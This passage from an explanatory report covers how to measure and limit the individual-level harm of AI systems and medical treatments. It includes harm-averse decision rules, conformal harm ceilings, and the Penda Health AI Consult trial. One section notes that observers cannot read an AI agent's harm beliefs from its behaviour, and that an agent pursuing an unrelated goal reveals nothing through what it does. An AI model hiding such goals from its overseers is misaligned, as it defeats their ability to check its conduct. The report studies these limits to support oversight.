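Gelman and Mikhaeil avoid this result by working out each player's chance of survival in both games before applying the rule. The chance rises from 5/6 to 6/7 for every player, so the score is

1/2 × (6/7 − 5/6) = +1/84

Losses still count double, but there are none because no player's chances get worse. The first calculation scores every possible pair of outcomes and then averages over chance, while the second averages over chance for each player and then scores the change.

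Gelman and Mikhaeil's snakebite case, where a different genetic condition makes each antidote fail, has the same numbers as the games but a different answer. Each patient's chance of survival is already zero or 100% with either antidote, so working it out first makes no difference. Switching to the second antidote moves 5 in 42 patients from certain survival to certain death, and the score remains −1/21. Gelman and Mikhaeil think that reluctance to switch can be reasonable in such a case. One possible reason is that redirecting deaths from some people to others reduces people's control over their own lives, but switching between the games harms no identifiable player.

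The two cases would look the same in a trial, since both produce death rates of 1/6 and 1/7. In another example from Gelman and Mikhaeil, a company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6. It can intervene, but it would then lose every customer whose number is divisible by 7 instead. Each customer's outcome is fixed, and anyone with the list could look it up, but the two groups do not differ in any way that matters. Gelman and Mikhaeil suggest that the company could treat the outcomes as chance. Their distinction therefore depends on which differences between people the decision-maker considers relevant, not on whether outcomes are fixed.

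That choice can change the verdict on an AI product. The assistant described earlier raises experienced workers' risk of a serious mistake from 10% to 30% and lowers new workers' risk from 30% to 10%. If we ignore experience, everyone's risk is 20% with or without the assistant, and the score is zero. If we take experience into account, half of the workers lose 20 points, which count in full, and the other half gain 20 points, which count as 10, so the average score is −5 points. Under a rule that counts losses more heavily than gains, describing people in more detail can lower the score but never raise it. A developer could therefore appear to do less harm by recording less about its users, so a regulator who used such a rule would have to specify which characteristics to record.

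### The case for giving harm extra weight

Sarvet and Stensrud describe a rule of this kind that Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang proposed for medicine. If a treatment would kill one patient and save another, the right decision saves a life in both cases, but the rule gives more weight to withholding the treatment from the first patient than to giving it to the second. Ben-Michael and colleagues base this on the maxim "first, do no harm", which they interpret to mean that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one.

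Richens and colleagues provide a version for any decision-maker, including an AI system. They subtract a penalty for harm from ordinary utility:

harm-penalized utility = utility − λ × harm

λ (lambda) measures the decision-maker's harm aversion. If it is zero, the decision-maker will accept any increase in harm that comes with an equal increase in benefit. If it is 1, each added unit of harm has to come with two units of benefit to be worthwhile.

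The two treatments from the beginning of the report show the effect. Both lead to recovery in 80% of patients, but treatment 2 kills 10% who would have recovered untreated and treatment 1 kills none. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 80 and treatment 2 scores 70. Treatment 2 would need a recovery rate of 90%, with no additional harm, to match treatment 1's score. From trial results alone, each score could be anywhere from 60 to 80, so the trial would not show which treatment was better.

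Harm aversion and risk aversion can lead to different choices. In another example from Richens and colleagues, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have received, or cancel the investment and return her $80. An assistant that maximizes her average return will multiply the investment by 20. A sufficiently risk-averse assistant will cancel it, even though there is a 58% chance that Alice would have received more than $80 if the assistant had done nothing. A sufficiently harm-averse assistant will make the trade, which is as uncertain as the original investment but can never leave her worse off than if the assistant had done nothing.

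### The objection that more people will die

Sarvet and Stensrud doubt that medical ethics requires extra weight for harm. They cite the ethicists Beauchamp and Childress, who say that doctors must avoid not only causing harm but also imposing risks of it, and judge doctors by a standard of due care. If trials find two treatments equally effective, a doctor who chooses either one normally meets that standard, even though switching from one to the other may kill some patients and save an equal number.

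They therefore offer an "interventionist" definition like the earlier one, but it considers expected utility only among patients who share a given patient's relevant features. A feature is relevant if doctors can measure it beforehand and know which option is better on average for people who have it.

In the snakebite case, switching to the second antidote is not harmful by this definition while nobody can test for the genetic conditions. Once a test exists, its result becomes a relevant feature, and giving the second antidote to someone who has only the second condition is harmful under both definitions. Sarvet and Stensrud's 2024 rejoinder made the same point about the treatment a patient intends to take. The two definitions therefore conflict only about people whom nobody can yet tell apart.

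The most serious objection to the asymmetric rule is that, in general, "more people will die" if policymakers use it. Sarvet and Stensrud explain that following the rule amounts to minimizing deaths under extra constraints, which can increase the number of deaths but never reduce it. Suppose the old antidote would fail in 7,000 of 42,000 snakebite patients and the new one in 6,000, but switching would kill 5,000 people whom the old one would have saved. If policymakers count those 5,000 deaths double, they keep the old antidote, and 1,000 more people die. Supporters can reply that they accept the additional deaths to avoid killing the 5,000. But neither the doctors nor the patients know who those 5,000 are when they choose an antidote, and every patient would have a better chance of survival with the new one.

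The rule also favors whichever option is already in use. Suppose the hospital already uses the better antidote and someone proposes the worse one. The switch would save 5 in 42 patients and kill 6 in 42, so its score is 1/2 × 5/42 − 6/42 = −1/12, and the rule rejects this switch too. Two hospitals with the same patients and evidence could therefore keep using different antidotes indefinitely because they bought different ones first. For an AI product, the version already in use would have the same advantage over any replacement.

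Dawid and Senn call the whole approach "dangerously misguided" and argue that decisions should depend on the outcomes that actually occur, as in traditional decision theory. Sarvet and Stensrud do not endorse either approach, but they consider the lack of direct evidence that response types exist a serious problem. Patients will almost never learn their type, so they cannot tell afterwards how well a decision turned out by the rule's own standard, and nobody can compare two policies by that standard through direct observation. They add that a government that bases regulation on response types makes everyone conform to an unverifiable metaphysical belief.

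Even people who accept the response types need a further rule for making decisions, because the harm rate is usually known only as a range, and reasonable rules can disagree. Suppose an AI aid reduces the treatment failure rate from 3.5% to 2%. Its harm rate could be anything from zero to 2%, and its benefit rate is 1.5 percentage points higher than its harm rate. If a failure that the aid causes scores −1 and one that it prevents scores +1/2, the total per 100 patients is between −0.25 and +0.75. Someone who prepares for the worst case would reject the aid, because the total might be negative. Someone who wants to minimize the largest possible regret would adopt it, because wrongly adopting it would lower the total by at most 0.25, while wrongly rejecting it would forgo up to 0.75. A larger trial would not settle the disagreement.

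### Is it coherent to care about what would have happened?

Gelman and Mikhaeil also argue that utilities which depend on unrealized outcomes violate the axioms of classical decision theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. The axioms require that a person can rank any two prospects, that the rankings are never circular, that mixing each of two prospects with the same third one does not reverse their order, and that preferences have no sudden jumps. People who violate the axioms may accept a series of trades that is certain to leave them poorer.

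Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) reply in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* that extra weight for harm can violate the axioms if a prospect consists only of what happens to people, but that the axioms hold if it also includes what would have happened to them under the other options. A doctor who thinks it worse to kill a patient than to let one die can then be consistent, because the two deaths are different prospects.

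Koch and colleagues also apply the roulette numbers to a judge who can release arrestees or impose cash bail, which may keep some of them in jail until trial. If the judge releases them, 1/6 are rearrested before trial, and with bail 1/7 are. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents the rearrest of about 14% of arrestees and causes the rearrest of about 12%. The score is −1/21, as in the roulette game, where it looked absurd. Here, though, Koch and colleagues find it reasonable for a judge to care more about the harm that the state's coercion causes than about the rearrests it prevents, and so to choose release.

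The example shows that the rule's advice is not always absurd, but it doesn't show that the judge needs a harm rate. Most people regard locking someone up as bad in itself. If bail is in itself more than 1/42 as bad as a rearrest, an ordinary utility also favors release, and that utility doesn't depend on what arrestees would otherwise have done. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary utility that treats one option as bad enough in itself can recommend the other option even when its outcomes are worse.

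Their criticism of Gelman and Mikhaeil's solution is stronger. The asymmetric rule scores pairs of definite outcomes, so someone has to choose how to extend it to probabilities. One formula compares the two chances of survival and favors the safer game. Another multiplies the chance of dying in one game by the chance of surviving the other, and gives −1/21 again. Both formulas agree with the original rule when the outcomes are certain. If everyone faces the same two risks, the first formula also removes the asymmetry, because it always selects the lower risk. The asymmetry returns if an option raises some people's risk and lowers others', as with the experienced and new workers.

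Koch and colleagues also address the circular comparisons that Sawant and Stensrud found among antibiotics. Each comparison in the circle involves only two of the three treatments, so the three results concern different situations and do not contradict one another. A doctor who has all three treatments available should evaluate them together, which always produces a ranking without circles. However, the order of two treatments may change when a third becomes available. This approach also gives little help to a developer who compares each new release only with the previous one.

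Many people seem to care about what might have been. In experiments that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in 1979, most people preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but most also preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. No utility that depends only on the money received can explain both choices, because the second pair of options divides the chances in the first pair by four. Koch and colleagues show that a utility that includes regret can explain them. Dawid and Senn could accept this evidence about how people choose and still deny that a hospital should choose the same way.

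### Which penalties for harm a trial can evaluate

Consistent preferences are of little use if no data can show which option satisfies them. In *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, Koch and Imai (2026) work out exactly when data can show this. They represent a decision-maker's values with a loss, a number for how bad a decision is given a person's outcomes under every option. They assume strong ignorability, which means that among people with the same recorded characteristics, the option each person received is unrelated to their potential outcomes, and everyone had some chance of receiving each option. A properly run randomized trial meets both conditions.

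A loss is additive if it is a sum of terms that each depend on the decision and only one of the person's potential outcomes. Koch and Imai prove that data identify the expected loss of every policy if and only if the loss is additive. Choosing the best policy requires only the differences in expected loss between policies. Data can identify these differences even if the loss also includes a term that combines several potential outcomes, as long as the decision does not affect that term.

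An extra penalty for harm is not additive, because whether someone is harmed depends on two outcomes at once. In the next table, an adverse outcome adds 1 to the loss, and using the system on someone it harms adds a further λ.

| Response type | Loss with the system | Loss with the baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed | 1 + λ | 0 | 1 + λ |
| Helped | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Adverse either way | 1 | 1 | 0 |
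| Fine either way | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying each difference by the share of people of that type and adding up gives

expected loss with the system − expected loss with the baseline = p1 − p0 + λ × harm rate

A trial gives p1 and p0, but the last term contains the harm rate. The harm rate drops out only if λ is set to zero, which removes the penalty.

The table can also be used to test other penalties. As the discussion of monotonicity showed, replacing one harmed person and one helped person with one who does badly either way and one who does well either way leaves p1 and p0 unchanged. A trial cannot detect this replacement, so it can rank the options only if the replacement also leaves the total difference in loss unchanged. The first two entries in the last column must therefore have the same sum as the other two, a condition Sarvet and Stensrud also give. The penalty for harm fails this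 test because the sums are λ and zero.

| When the extra penalty λ applies | Harmed + helped | Adverse either way + fine either way | Can a trial rank the options? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the system on someone it harms | λ | 0 | No |
| Using it on someone it harms, or withholding it from someone it would help | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Using it on anyone who would have been fine without it | λ | λ | Yes |

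The second penalty passes the test because it treats harming and failing to help as equally bad. The expected difference becomes (1 + λ)(p1 − p0), so the penalty doesn't change the ranking. The third penalizes unnecessary use. Developers can evaluate it with a trial because it depends only on the outcome under the baseline, but it applies equally to people whom the system harms and to people who do well either way.

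Koch and Imai show that this pattern is general. When there are only two options, every additive loss ranks policies the same way as some ordinary loss that depends only on the chosen option and its outcome. A developer deciding between an AI system and a single baseline can therefore use either an asymmetric harm penalty that the trial cannot evaluate or a penalty that the trial can evaluate but that adds nothing to an ordinary comparison.

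With three or more options, an additive loss can lead to decisions that no ordinary loss would recommend. Suppose a judge can release, supervise or detain an arrestee. The judge may regret detaining someone who would have committed no crime under supervision, or supervising someone who would have committed none if released. Each regret depends on only one unrealized outcome, so the loss is additive. An additional penalty for releasing someone who commits a crime that supervision would have prevented depends on two outcomes at once, so data cannot evaluate it. A hospital could also use an additive loss, by penalizing the choice to let an AI system act alone when AI advice to a doctor would have been enough.

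Koch and Imai also provide a procedure for checking, without data, whether a loss is additive, so a developer can find out before a trial whether the trial's results could answer the question. For yes-or-no outcomes, a suitable monotonicity assumption makes every loss additive. With two options this is to be expected, because such an assumption already determines the harm rate.

If a decision-maker still wants to penalize harm, the bounds on the harm rate can sometimes settle the decision anyway. The formula above shows that the system is the better option, whatever its true harm rate, if

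p0 − p1 > λ × highest possible harm rate

In the trial of treatment 2, for example, the death rate falls from 50% to 20% and the harm rate is at most 20%, so the condition holds for any λ below 1.5. Giving the treatment is right if a death it causes counts less than 2.5 times as much as a death it prevents. For the sepsis drug Xigris, the condition holds for a much narrower range of weights. Xigris lowered deaths from 31% to about 25%, so the harm rate could be as high as 25%, and the trial data are enough to justify giving the drug only if a death caused counts less than about 1.24 times as much as a death prevented. A developer can calculate this break-even weight from p1 and p0 alone and leave regulators to decide whether harm deserves more weight than that. Policies that limit the harm rate instead of weighting it also have to use the range of possible harm rates.

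## Keeping harm below a ceiling without knowing the rate

A developer can keep the harm rate below a limit, called a harm ceiling, without knowing the rate. The true rate cannot exceed its upper bound, so keeping the upper bound below 1% also keeps the harm rate below 1%, whatever its exact value.

If the upper bound for the whole population is too high, the developer can offer the system to fewer people, because the system cannot directly harm someone who doesn't receive it. In the earlier workplace example, giving the AI assistant only to new workers lowered the upper bound from 20% to 5%.

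With dozens of recorded characteristics, the developer has to predict each person's risks with a model. The developer could start with the people who look safest, add up their predicted upper bounds and stop when the total reaches the ceiling. When Jin and Egami simulated this plan with a ceiling of 10% and data on 500 to 2,000 people, the true harm rate far exceeded it. Every model makes errors, and the people with the lowest predicted harm tend to be those whose risk the model has underestimated.

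### How conformal policy learning works

Jin and Egami's own method, conformal policy learning, avoids this problem by checking the model against trial participants whose data it has never seen. With α (alpha) as the ceiling, the method guarantees that

P(the person gets the system, Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0) ≤ α

The developer first splits the trial participants into two groups and uses the first group to train a model of the two risks, p1(X) and p0(X). The developer then uses the model to rank people. A good way to do this is to divide the predicted fall in risk, p0(X) − p1(X), by the highest possible harm rate among similar people, which is the smaller of p1(X) and 1 − p0(X). People whose predicted fall in risk is large relative to their highest possible harm rate then come first.

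The second part of the data is for calibration. Nobody can see which of these participants the system would harm, but anyone it would harm does badly with it and well without it. A bad outcome in the arm that uses the system, or a good outcome in the arm that doesn't, can therefore stand in for harm.

| Trial arm | Participants to mark as possibly harmed | Share marked among people with characteristics X |
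|---|---|---|
| AI system | Those who had the adverse outcome | p1(X) |
| Baseline | Those who did not have it | 1 − p0(X) |

Everyone the system would harm gets a mark, whichever arm they were in. Many people it would not harm also get one, so the number of people marked can be higher than the number the system would harm, but never lower.

For each kind of person, the developer uses the arm with fewer marks, which overstates the harm rate the least. In a trial like that of AI Consult, where treatment fails for about 2% of patients, the AI arm marks about 2% of them and the baseline arm about 98%, so the developer keeps the AI arm and drops the baseline arm. If nearly everyone has the bad outcome without the system, the baseline arm marks few people and is more informative. In a trial with equal arms, each participant had the same chance of being assigned to the arm that the developer keeps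 for people like them, so the remaining half still represents the population.

For each new person, the developer then calculates a p-value:

p = (1 + marked participants who rank at least as high as the new person) / (1 + all remaining calibration participants)

The new person gets the system if p is at most α. A developer who wants the best average outcome also requires the model to predict a lower risk with the system than without it.

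Suppose 999 calibration participants remain and the ceiling is 1%. If six marked participants rank at least as high as a new person, p is 7/1,000, or 0.7%, so the person gets the system. If twelve do, p is 1.3%, so the person doesn't get it. In effect, the developer goes down the ranking, giving people the system, and stops just before the tenth marked participant.

Counting the new person along with the 999 participants shows why this keeps harm to at most 1%. If the system would harm the new person, they get it only if at most nine marked participants rank at least as high. Everyone the system would harm is marked, so the new person must then be among the ten highest-ranked people it would harm. At most ten of the 1,000 people fit that description, and the new person is equally likely to be any of the 1,000. The chance that the new person both gets the system and is harmed by it is therefore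 at most 10/1,000.

The ceiling holds even if the model is wrong. If the model ranks people badly, marked participants appear near the top of the ranking and few people get the system. If it picks the less informative arm, more participants are marked than necessary, and again few people get the system. Jin and Egami also prove that, as the data grow and the predictions become accurate, no other rule that keeps the highest possible harm rate below α achieves a better average outcome.

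The guarantee is weaker for logged data. It needs the same conditions that Kallus's bounds need for such data, and even then the ceiling holds only approximately, in large samples. In simulations where Jin and Egami deliberately used wrong models of both who uses the system and how risk depends on the characteristics, the harm rate rose moderately above the ceiling.

### AI conversations about conspiracy theories

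Jin and Egami applied the method to a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their belief in it. Some then talked with a GPT model instructed to talk them out of it, while the rest had a neutral conversation with the model. The persuasive conversations reduced belief by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

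In the new analysis, the adverse outcome is a belief score of 50 or more after the conversation. The baseline is a neutral conversation, so the system harms someone who would have scored below 50 after that but scores 50 or more after the AI tries to persuade them. Jin and Egami set the ceiling at 2.5%. They used 40% of participants to train the model, 40% for calibration and the remaining 667 to test the resulting rule. The characteristics included age, education, religion, political views, trust in AI, the initial belief score and a numerical summary of the conspiracy theory's text.

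| Who gets the persuasive conversation | People out of 667 | Still believe afterwards | Estimated highest harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 0 | 90.0% | 0% |
| A random 2.5% | 16 | 89.6% | 0.1% |
| Conformal rule, best average outcome | 605 | 74.6% | 2.5% |
| Conformal rule, most people treated | 615 | 75.0% | 2.1% |
| Everyone | 667 | 72.6% | 3.9% |

The rule aiming for the best average outcome gave the conversation to 91% of people and kept most of its benefit. Jin and Egami write that treating everyone violates the ceiling because its harm rate is 3.9%. But the last column gives estimated upper bounds, so the true harm rate of treating everyone may well be below 2.5%, though the data don't rule out a higher rate.

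The result depended heavily on the characteristics. Without them, the upper bound on harm from treating everyone would be 10%, the share of people who no longer believed after a neutral chat. The rule mainly selected people with firm initial beliefs. Few of them would have stopped believing after a neutral chat, so the persuasive conversation could harm few of them. Familiarity with AI and trust in it had little effect on who was selected.

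Compared with treating everyone, the rule left another 2% of people believing their conspiracy theory, while lowering the highest possible harm rate by about 1.5 percentage points. If treating everyone would have harmed fewer than 2.5%, the developer gave up that benefit to meet a ceiling that would have been met without the rule. These estimates are rough. The rule's 2.5% has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, so the test group alone could not confirm that the rule met its ceiling, and the assurance comes from the calibration argument instead.

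### What a 1% ceiling permits

A ceiling of 1% allows an expected 10,000 people to be harmed for every million to whom the developer applies the rule. That million includes people who do not get the system, so the harm rate among those who do may be higher than 1%. If the rule gives the system to only 5% of people, a 1% overall rate could mean that the system harms one in five of those who get it.

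The 1% is also an average over all the trials that the developer might have run. A particular trial may by chance include too few marked participants near the top of the ranking, which makes the rule too permissive for everyone who comes later. With 999 calibration participants, if the system harms as many people as the marks allow, nearly half of all trials would produce a rule with a harm rate above 1%, and about one in twenty would produce a rule with a rate above 1.6%. Applying the rule to more people does not average out this error, because every decision relies on the same calibration data.

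A regulator might instead want 95% confidence that the rule from this particular trial harms at most 1%. The developer would then have to stop before the fifth marked participant rather than the tenth, and fewer people would get the system.

Individuals and subgroups get no assurance from the overall figure. Under a 1% ceiling, the system could harm half of a group that makes up 2% of the population, provided it harmed nobody else. Jin and Egami suggest running the procedure separately within each group that needs protection, using only calibration participants from that group. This works, but small groups may lose access because the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration participants. With 50 participants, that is about 2%, so nobody in the group would get the system under a 1% ceiling. For the same reason, a 0.1% ceiling requires at least 999 calibration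 participants, even if none of them has a mark.

A developer can also meet the ceiling without any data by offering the system to a random 1% of people, because the system cannot harm more people than it reaches. In the conspiracy experiment, the equivalent rule treated 16 people and achieved almost nothing. Meeting a ceiling is therefore no evidence that a developer can tell who is at risk. A report that a system meets a ceiling should also state how many people get the system and how much they benefit on average.

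The guarantee depends on new users resembling the trial participants. If only the mix of recorded characteristics changes, for example because users are older, the developer can correct for it by giving more weight to older participants, but weighting cannot correct for unrecorded differences. The guarantee also depends on the AI system being the one tested in the trial. An updated model, a new prompt or a different interface may harm different people, and the old calibration data contain no information about that.

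### Assuming that the two outcomes tend to agree

The conformal method makes no assumption about how a person's two outcomes are related, so it has to allow for the worst relationship that fits the data. *Trustworthy Policy Learning under the Counterfactual No-Harm Criterion* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) assumes that these outcomes are not negatively correlated among people with the same recorded characteristics. As in the earlier analysis of the correlation ρ, this lowers the upper bound on the harm rate for each kind of person to the product of p1(X) and 1 − p0(X). In a group where 30% do badly with the system and 60% do badly without it, the highest possible harm rate falls from 30% to 12%, so the system can be used for more people under the same ceiling.

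Li and colleagues measured the difference on two datasets, one from a programme of home visits for infants and one from a job training programme. They kept the participants' real characteristics but simulated both outcomes for each person, so they could count the people harmed. The ceilings were 13 of the 672 infants and 50 of the 2,570 people in the jobs data. The net gain in the table is the number helped minus the number harmed.

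| Rule | Infants: net gain | Infants: harmed | Jobs: net gain | Jobs: harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best average outcome, no ceiling | 158 | 19 | 584 | 114 |
| Ceiling, assuming no negative correlation | 84 | 10 | 237 | 43 |
| Ceiling, no such assumption | 49 | 6 | 114 | 17 |

For the infants, the ceiling without the assumption eliminated 109 of the 158 net good outcomes, and adding the assumption recovered 35 of those lost. The remaining loss was still large, with 74 fewer net good outcomes to spare nine infants from harm. Under both ceilings, harm stayed below the permitted level because the rules had to guard against more harm than occurred.

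The simulation favored the assumption because it generated each person's two outcomes independently, given their characteristics. When Jin and Egami simulated people whose outcomes were as negatively correlated as possible, the 2023 method harmed far more people than its ceiling allowed, and a trial would not have revealed this to the developer. Missing characteristics contributed to the failure in some of those simulations.

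Li and colleagues also tested a rule that counts only good outcomes among people who receive the treatment, as an advertiser might count purchases by people who saw an advertisement. That count includes people who would have done well anyway. The rule harmed 64 of the 65 infants whom the programme could have harmed. A developer who judges an AI product only by its users' results risks the same mistake.

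### Choosing among several systems

Developers often have several versions of a system, and users may already be on different ones. Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, study how to move people from their current option to a better one while keeping the highest possible harm below a ceiling. They think it is often unrealistic to require that a policy for a whole population harm nobody, so they ask who should switch first.

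For yes-or-no outcomes, the proposed solution is to rank groups by the average gain from their best option divided by the highest possible harm of switching to it, then switch people in that order, starting with the highest ratio, until the total possible harm reaches the ceiling. People who switch go straight to the best option for their group, because passing through an intermediate version offers no advantage.

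The next table restates their example with an adverse outcome. The example has two groups of people and three options, and each combination of group and current option covers a sixth of the population. The table omits the two combinations in which people already have their best option.

| Group and current option | Current risk | Risk with best option | Average gain | Highest possible harm | Gain divided by harm |
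|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, option A | 85% | 35% | 50 points | 15% | 3.3 |
| Group 1, option C | 80% | 35% | 45 points | 20% | 2.3 |
| Group 2, option A | 45% | 5% | 40 points | 5% | 8.0 |
| Group 2, option B | 35% | 5% | 30 points | 5% | 6.0 |

Switching everyone in group 2 to their best option uses much less of the permitted harm than switching group 1, although a developer who looked only at average gains would start with group 1. If the ceiling is 1.67% of the whole population, switching everyone in the last two rows reaches it exactly and lowers the population's average risk by 11.7 points. Switching people in the first row instead would reach the ceiling after two thirds of them and lower the average risk by 5.6 points.

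Without any ceiling, switching everyone would lower the average risk by 27.5 points, with a harm rate of at most 7.5%. The ceiling therefore reduces the benefit by 15.8 points, even with the best possible order. A developer can apply the method without assuming anything about how outcomes are related, or can assume that they are not negatively correlated. That assumption is untestable, but it can change who gets the better system first. In the example, it moves the first row from third place to second. Scauda and colleagues also treat each group's risks as known, whereas a developer has to estimate them and would need further protection against estimation errors.

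Because this approach measures harm relative to each person's current option, the baseline moves whenever the developer makes a change. If ten successive releases each meet a 1% ceiling relative to the previous release, the last one could harm up to 10% of people relative to the original version. A developer who wants a ceiling for the whole series has to divide it among the releases or keep testing new releases against the original version.

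### Decisions that follow one another

An AI tutor or a treatment programme makes many decisions about the same person. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns from such sequences which action in each situation leads to the best total outcome. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) gives an example with four patients who each have surgery or medication at two points. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but at each point it leaves half of the patients worse off than medication would have. Surgery followed by medication gives a total of 29 and lowers the average harm rate from 1/2 to 1/4.

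Their method subtracts a penalty, β (beta) times the estimated harm rate, from the outcome of each action and applies an ordinary learning algorithm to the adjusted outcomes. In the example, surgery at the second point is only 0.25 better per patient than medication and harms half the patients, so any β above 0.5 favors medication. The penalty does not set a ceiling on harm, because an action with a large enough average benefit can still go ahead, however many people it harms.

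To estimate the harm rate, they assume a copula, a formula that combines two separate distributions of outcomes into a joint one, and choose the correlation ρ between the outcomes in advance. For outcomes that follow a bell curve, where higher is better, the harm rate is

Φ(−average gain / σ), with σ² = σ1² + σ0² − 2ρσ1σ0

Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, and σ1 and σ0 are the standard deviations of the outcome under the two actions. Suppose an action raises the average outcome by 1 and both standard deviations are 2. The harm rate is 36% if ρ is 0, 31% if it is 0.5, and 13% if it is 0.9. The data are the same in each case, so the developer's choice of ρ largely determines how strongly the penalty discourages the action. The paper recommends trying a range of values for ρ and checking whether the conclusions change.

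The penalty also misses harm that appears later, because it compares outcomes at each point separately. In the high school experiment, for example, a penalty on the practice results alone would not count the harm to a student who solved more problems with plain ChatGPT and then failed the test. The algorithm would count the failed test only as part of the average total.

### Relying on the AI system's own judgment

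A developer might instead let the AI system decide when its help would do harm. A harm-averse assistant like the one that managed Alice's investment needs an internal estimate of harm, and its developer would want to know that estimate. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much an observer can learn about such an estimate from the system's behaviour.

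The paper describes an AI agent as if a model of the world guided its choices, and calls any probability derived from that model a belief. The observer sees the agent's decisions and their results but not the model. The paper assumes that the agent chooses whatever it expects to give the best average outcome, and that its beliefs about the effects of each decision match the effects the observer sees. Its belief about the harm rate must then lie within the Fréchet bounds. (The formula in the paper's theorem bounds the share of people who do well either way, but the Fréchet bounds on the harm rate follow from the paper's definition of harm.) An agent that correctly predicted AI Consult's failure rates could believe that the aid harms 0.2% of patients or 2.2%. It would behave the same way in both cases, because it needs only p1 and p0 to maximize the average outcome. An agent that penalized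 harm might reveal more by declining to act when acting would help on average, but the observer would have to know the size of the penalty to interpret the refusal.

The range widens if the agent's beliefs match reality only approximately. If the agent pursues a goal unrelated to the outcome that the observer measures, its behavior reveals nothing about the harm it expects to cause. On fairness, Bellot and colleagues prove that behavior can never establish that an agent believes a person would have fared better or worse as a member of a different group.

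Using an AI in new conditions adds to the uncertainty. In one example, a medical AI has learned the exact effects of two treatments, and its developer wants to use it for patients who also take a drug that changes their blood pressure. Two different internal models fit everything the AI has done so far, but one would lead it to choose the first treatment for these patients and the other would lead it to choose the second. A good record in the original setting would not show which treatment the AI would choose.

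Asking the system to estimate the harm rate does not solve the problem. A system that has learned from trial data can predict p1 and p0 perfectly and still be wrong about how the two outcomes pair up within individuals, and no later result would expose the error.

The AI system's judgment can still be useful for ranking people by their risk of harm. Conformal policy learning works with any score that depends only on information available before the decision, so a developer could use the system's risk ratings to order the calibration participants. Better ratings let more people get the system under the same ceiling. Even if the ratings are bad, the ceiling holds on average, provided that the system never saw the calibration participants' outcomes and the developer does not change the system afterwards.

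## What developers and regulators can claim

A developer can defend several claims about an AI system with data, including an upper limit on harm. The table sorts common claims by the data and assumptions they need.

| Can data support it? | Claim | Data needed | Assumptions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The system changes the average rate of an outcome by a stated amount | A randomized trial, or logs that record every relevant difference between users and non-users | One person's use does not affect others, and people with missing outcomes resemble the rest |
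| Yes | The system harms at most x% of people | Follow-up of a representative sample of users, with missing people counted as adverse outcomes | Future users resemble those in the sample |
| Yes | The system harms at least x% of people | A trial in which the system raises the risk overall or in some group, or a trial combined with logs | As for average effects, and any logs cover the same population as the trial |
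| Yes | The new version fails on x% of the cases that the old one got right | Both versions' outputs for the same cases | Testers know the right answers and state how they paired random outputs |
| Only with a named assumption | The system harms exactly x% of people | A randomized trial | Monotonicity, independence or a chosen correlation |
| No | The system harmed no one | Group averages are never enough | Monotonicity, which assumes the conclusion |

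A developer can also choose the ceiling first and then restrict who gets the system, as in conformal policy learning. Readers often have to guess which row a published claim about an AI product belongs to.

### Fewer errors on average

Penda Health, which operates the Kenyan clinics in the 2026 trial of AI Consult, had earlier run a larger study of the aid with OpenAI. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians with the aid made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those without it. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Penda gave the aid to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, and the study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the aid, rated the records of 5,666 visits on a five-point scale, where a score of 1 or 2 counted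 as an error.

The data support the 16% figure, which is a relative reduction in an average, with a 95% interval from 7% to 24%. Korom and colleagues also calculate that AI Consult prevented, on balance, one diagnostic error for every 18 visits. That is a fall of 5.5 percentage points, so the error rates must have been about 34.5% without AI Consult and 29% with it. These rates are compatible with AI Consult having introduced a diagnostic error in anywhere from none to 29% of visits. The harm rate is zero if AI Consult never causes such an error, and 19% if errors with and without it are independent.

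Korom and colleagues project that AI Consult would avert diagnostic errors in 22,000 of Penda's 400,000 visits a year. This is a net figure, so AI Consult might prevent errors in 22,000 visits and cause none, or prevent them in 138,000 and cause them in 116,000. The phrase "a net reduction of 22,000 visits with a diagnostic error" would cover both possibilities.

Physicians in this study also had to judge whether each record contained a diagnostic error. The published agreement statistics imply that two physicians who read the same record disagreed in roughly a third of cases.

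Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit to ask how they felt. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Among these patients, at most 3.8% would have felt better without AI Consult but did not feel better with it. But more than 60% of patients did not answer, and if none of them were feeling better, the upper limit would be 63%.

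Some adverse outcomes are less common when care is worse. Patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere if their clinician had prescribed inappropriate medicines (7.9%) than if all the medicines were appropriate (12.3%), perhaps because they received the drugs they wanted. A developer who chose "sought care elsewhere" as the adverse outcome could make a product look safer by encouraging unnecessary prescriptions.

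### What expert reviewers can find

OpenAI made a stronger claim about the same study in *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025): "In no case did AI Consult recommendations lead to harm." Its evidence was a review of 12 patient safety reports, which Penda's staff can file when they notice harm or a near miss. Seven of the reports came from the AI group, which had 20,589 visits. This evidence supports only the claim that Penda's reviewers found no harm caused by AI Consult's advice in those seven reports.

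In three of the seven, AI Consult failed to suggest a safer alternative. One concerned a drug that doctors should not prescribe in the first three months of pregnancy. Korom and colleagues do not count these cases as harm from AI Consult, because the aid did not change what the clinician did. That is correct if the clinician would have made the same mistake alone. But a clinician who expects the aid to catch dangerous prescriptions may check less carefully, and the record of the visit would not show whether this happened.

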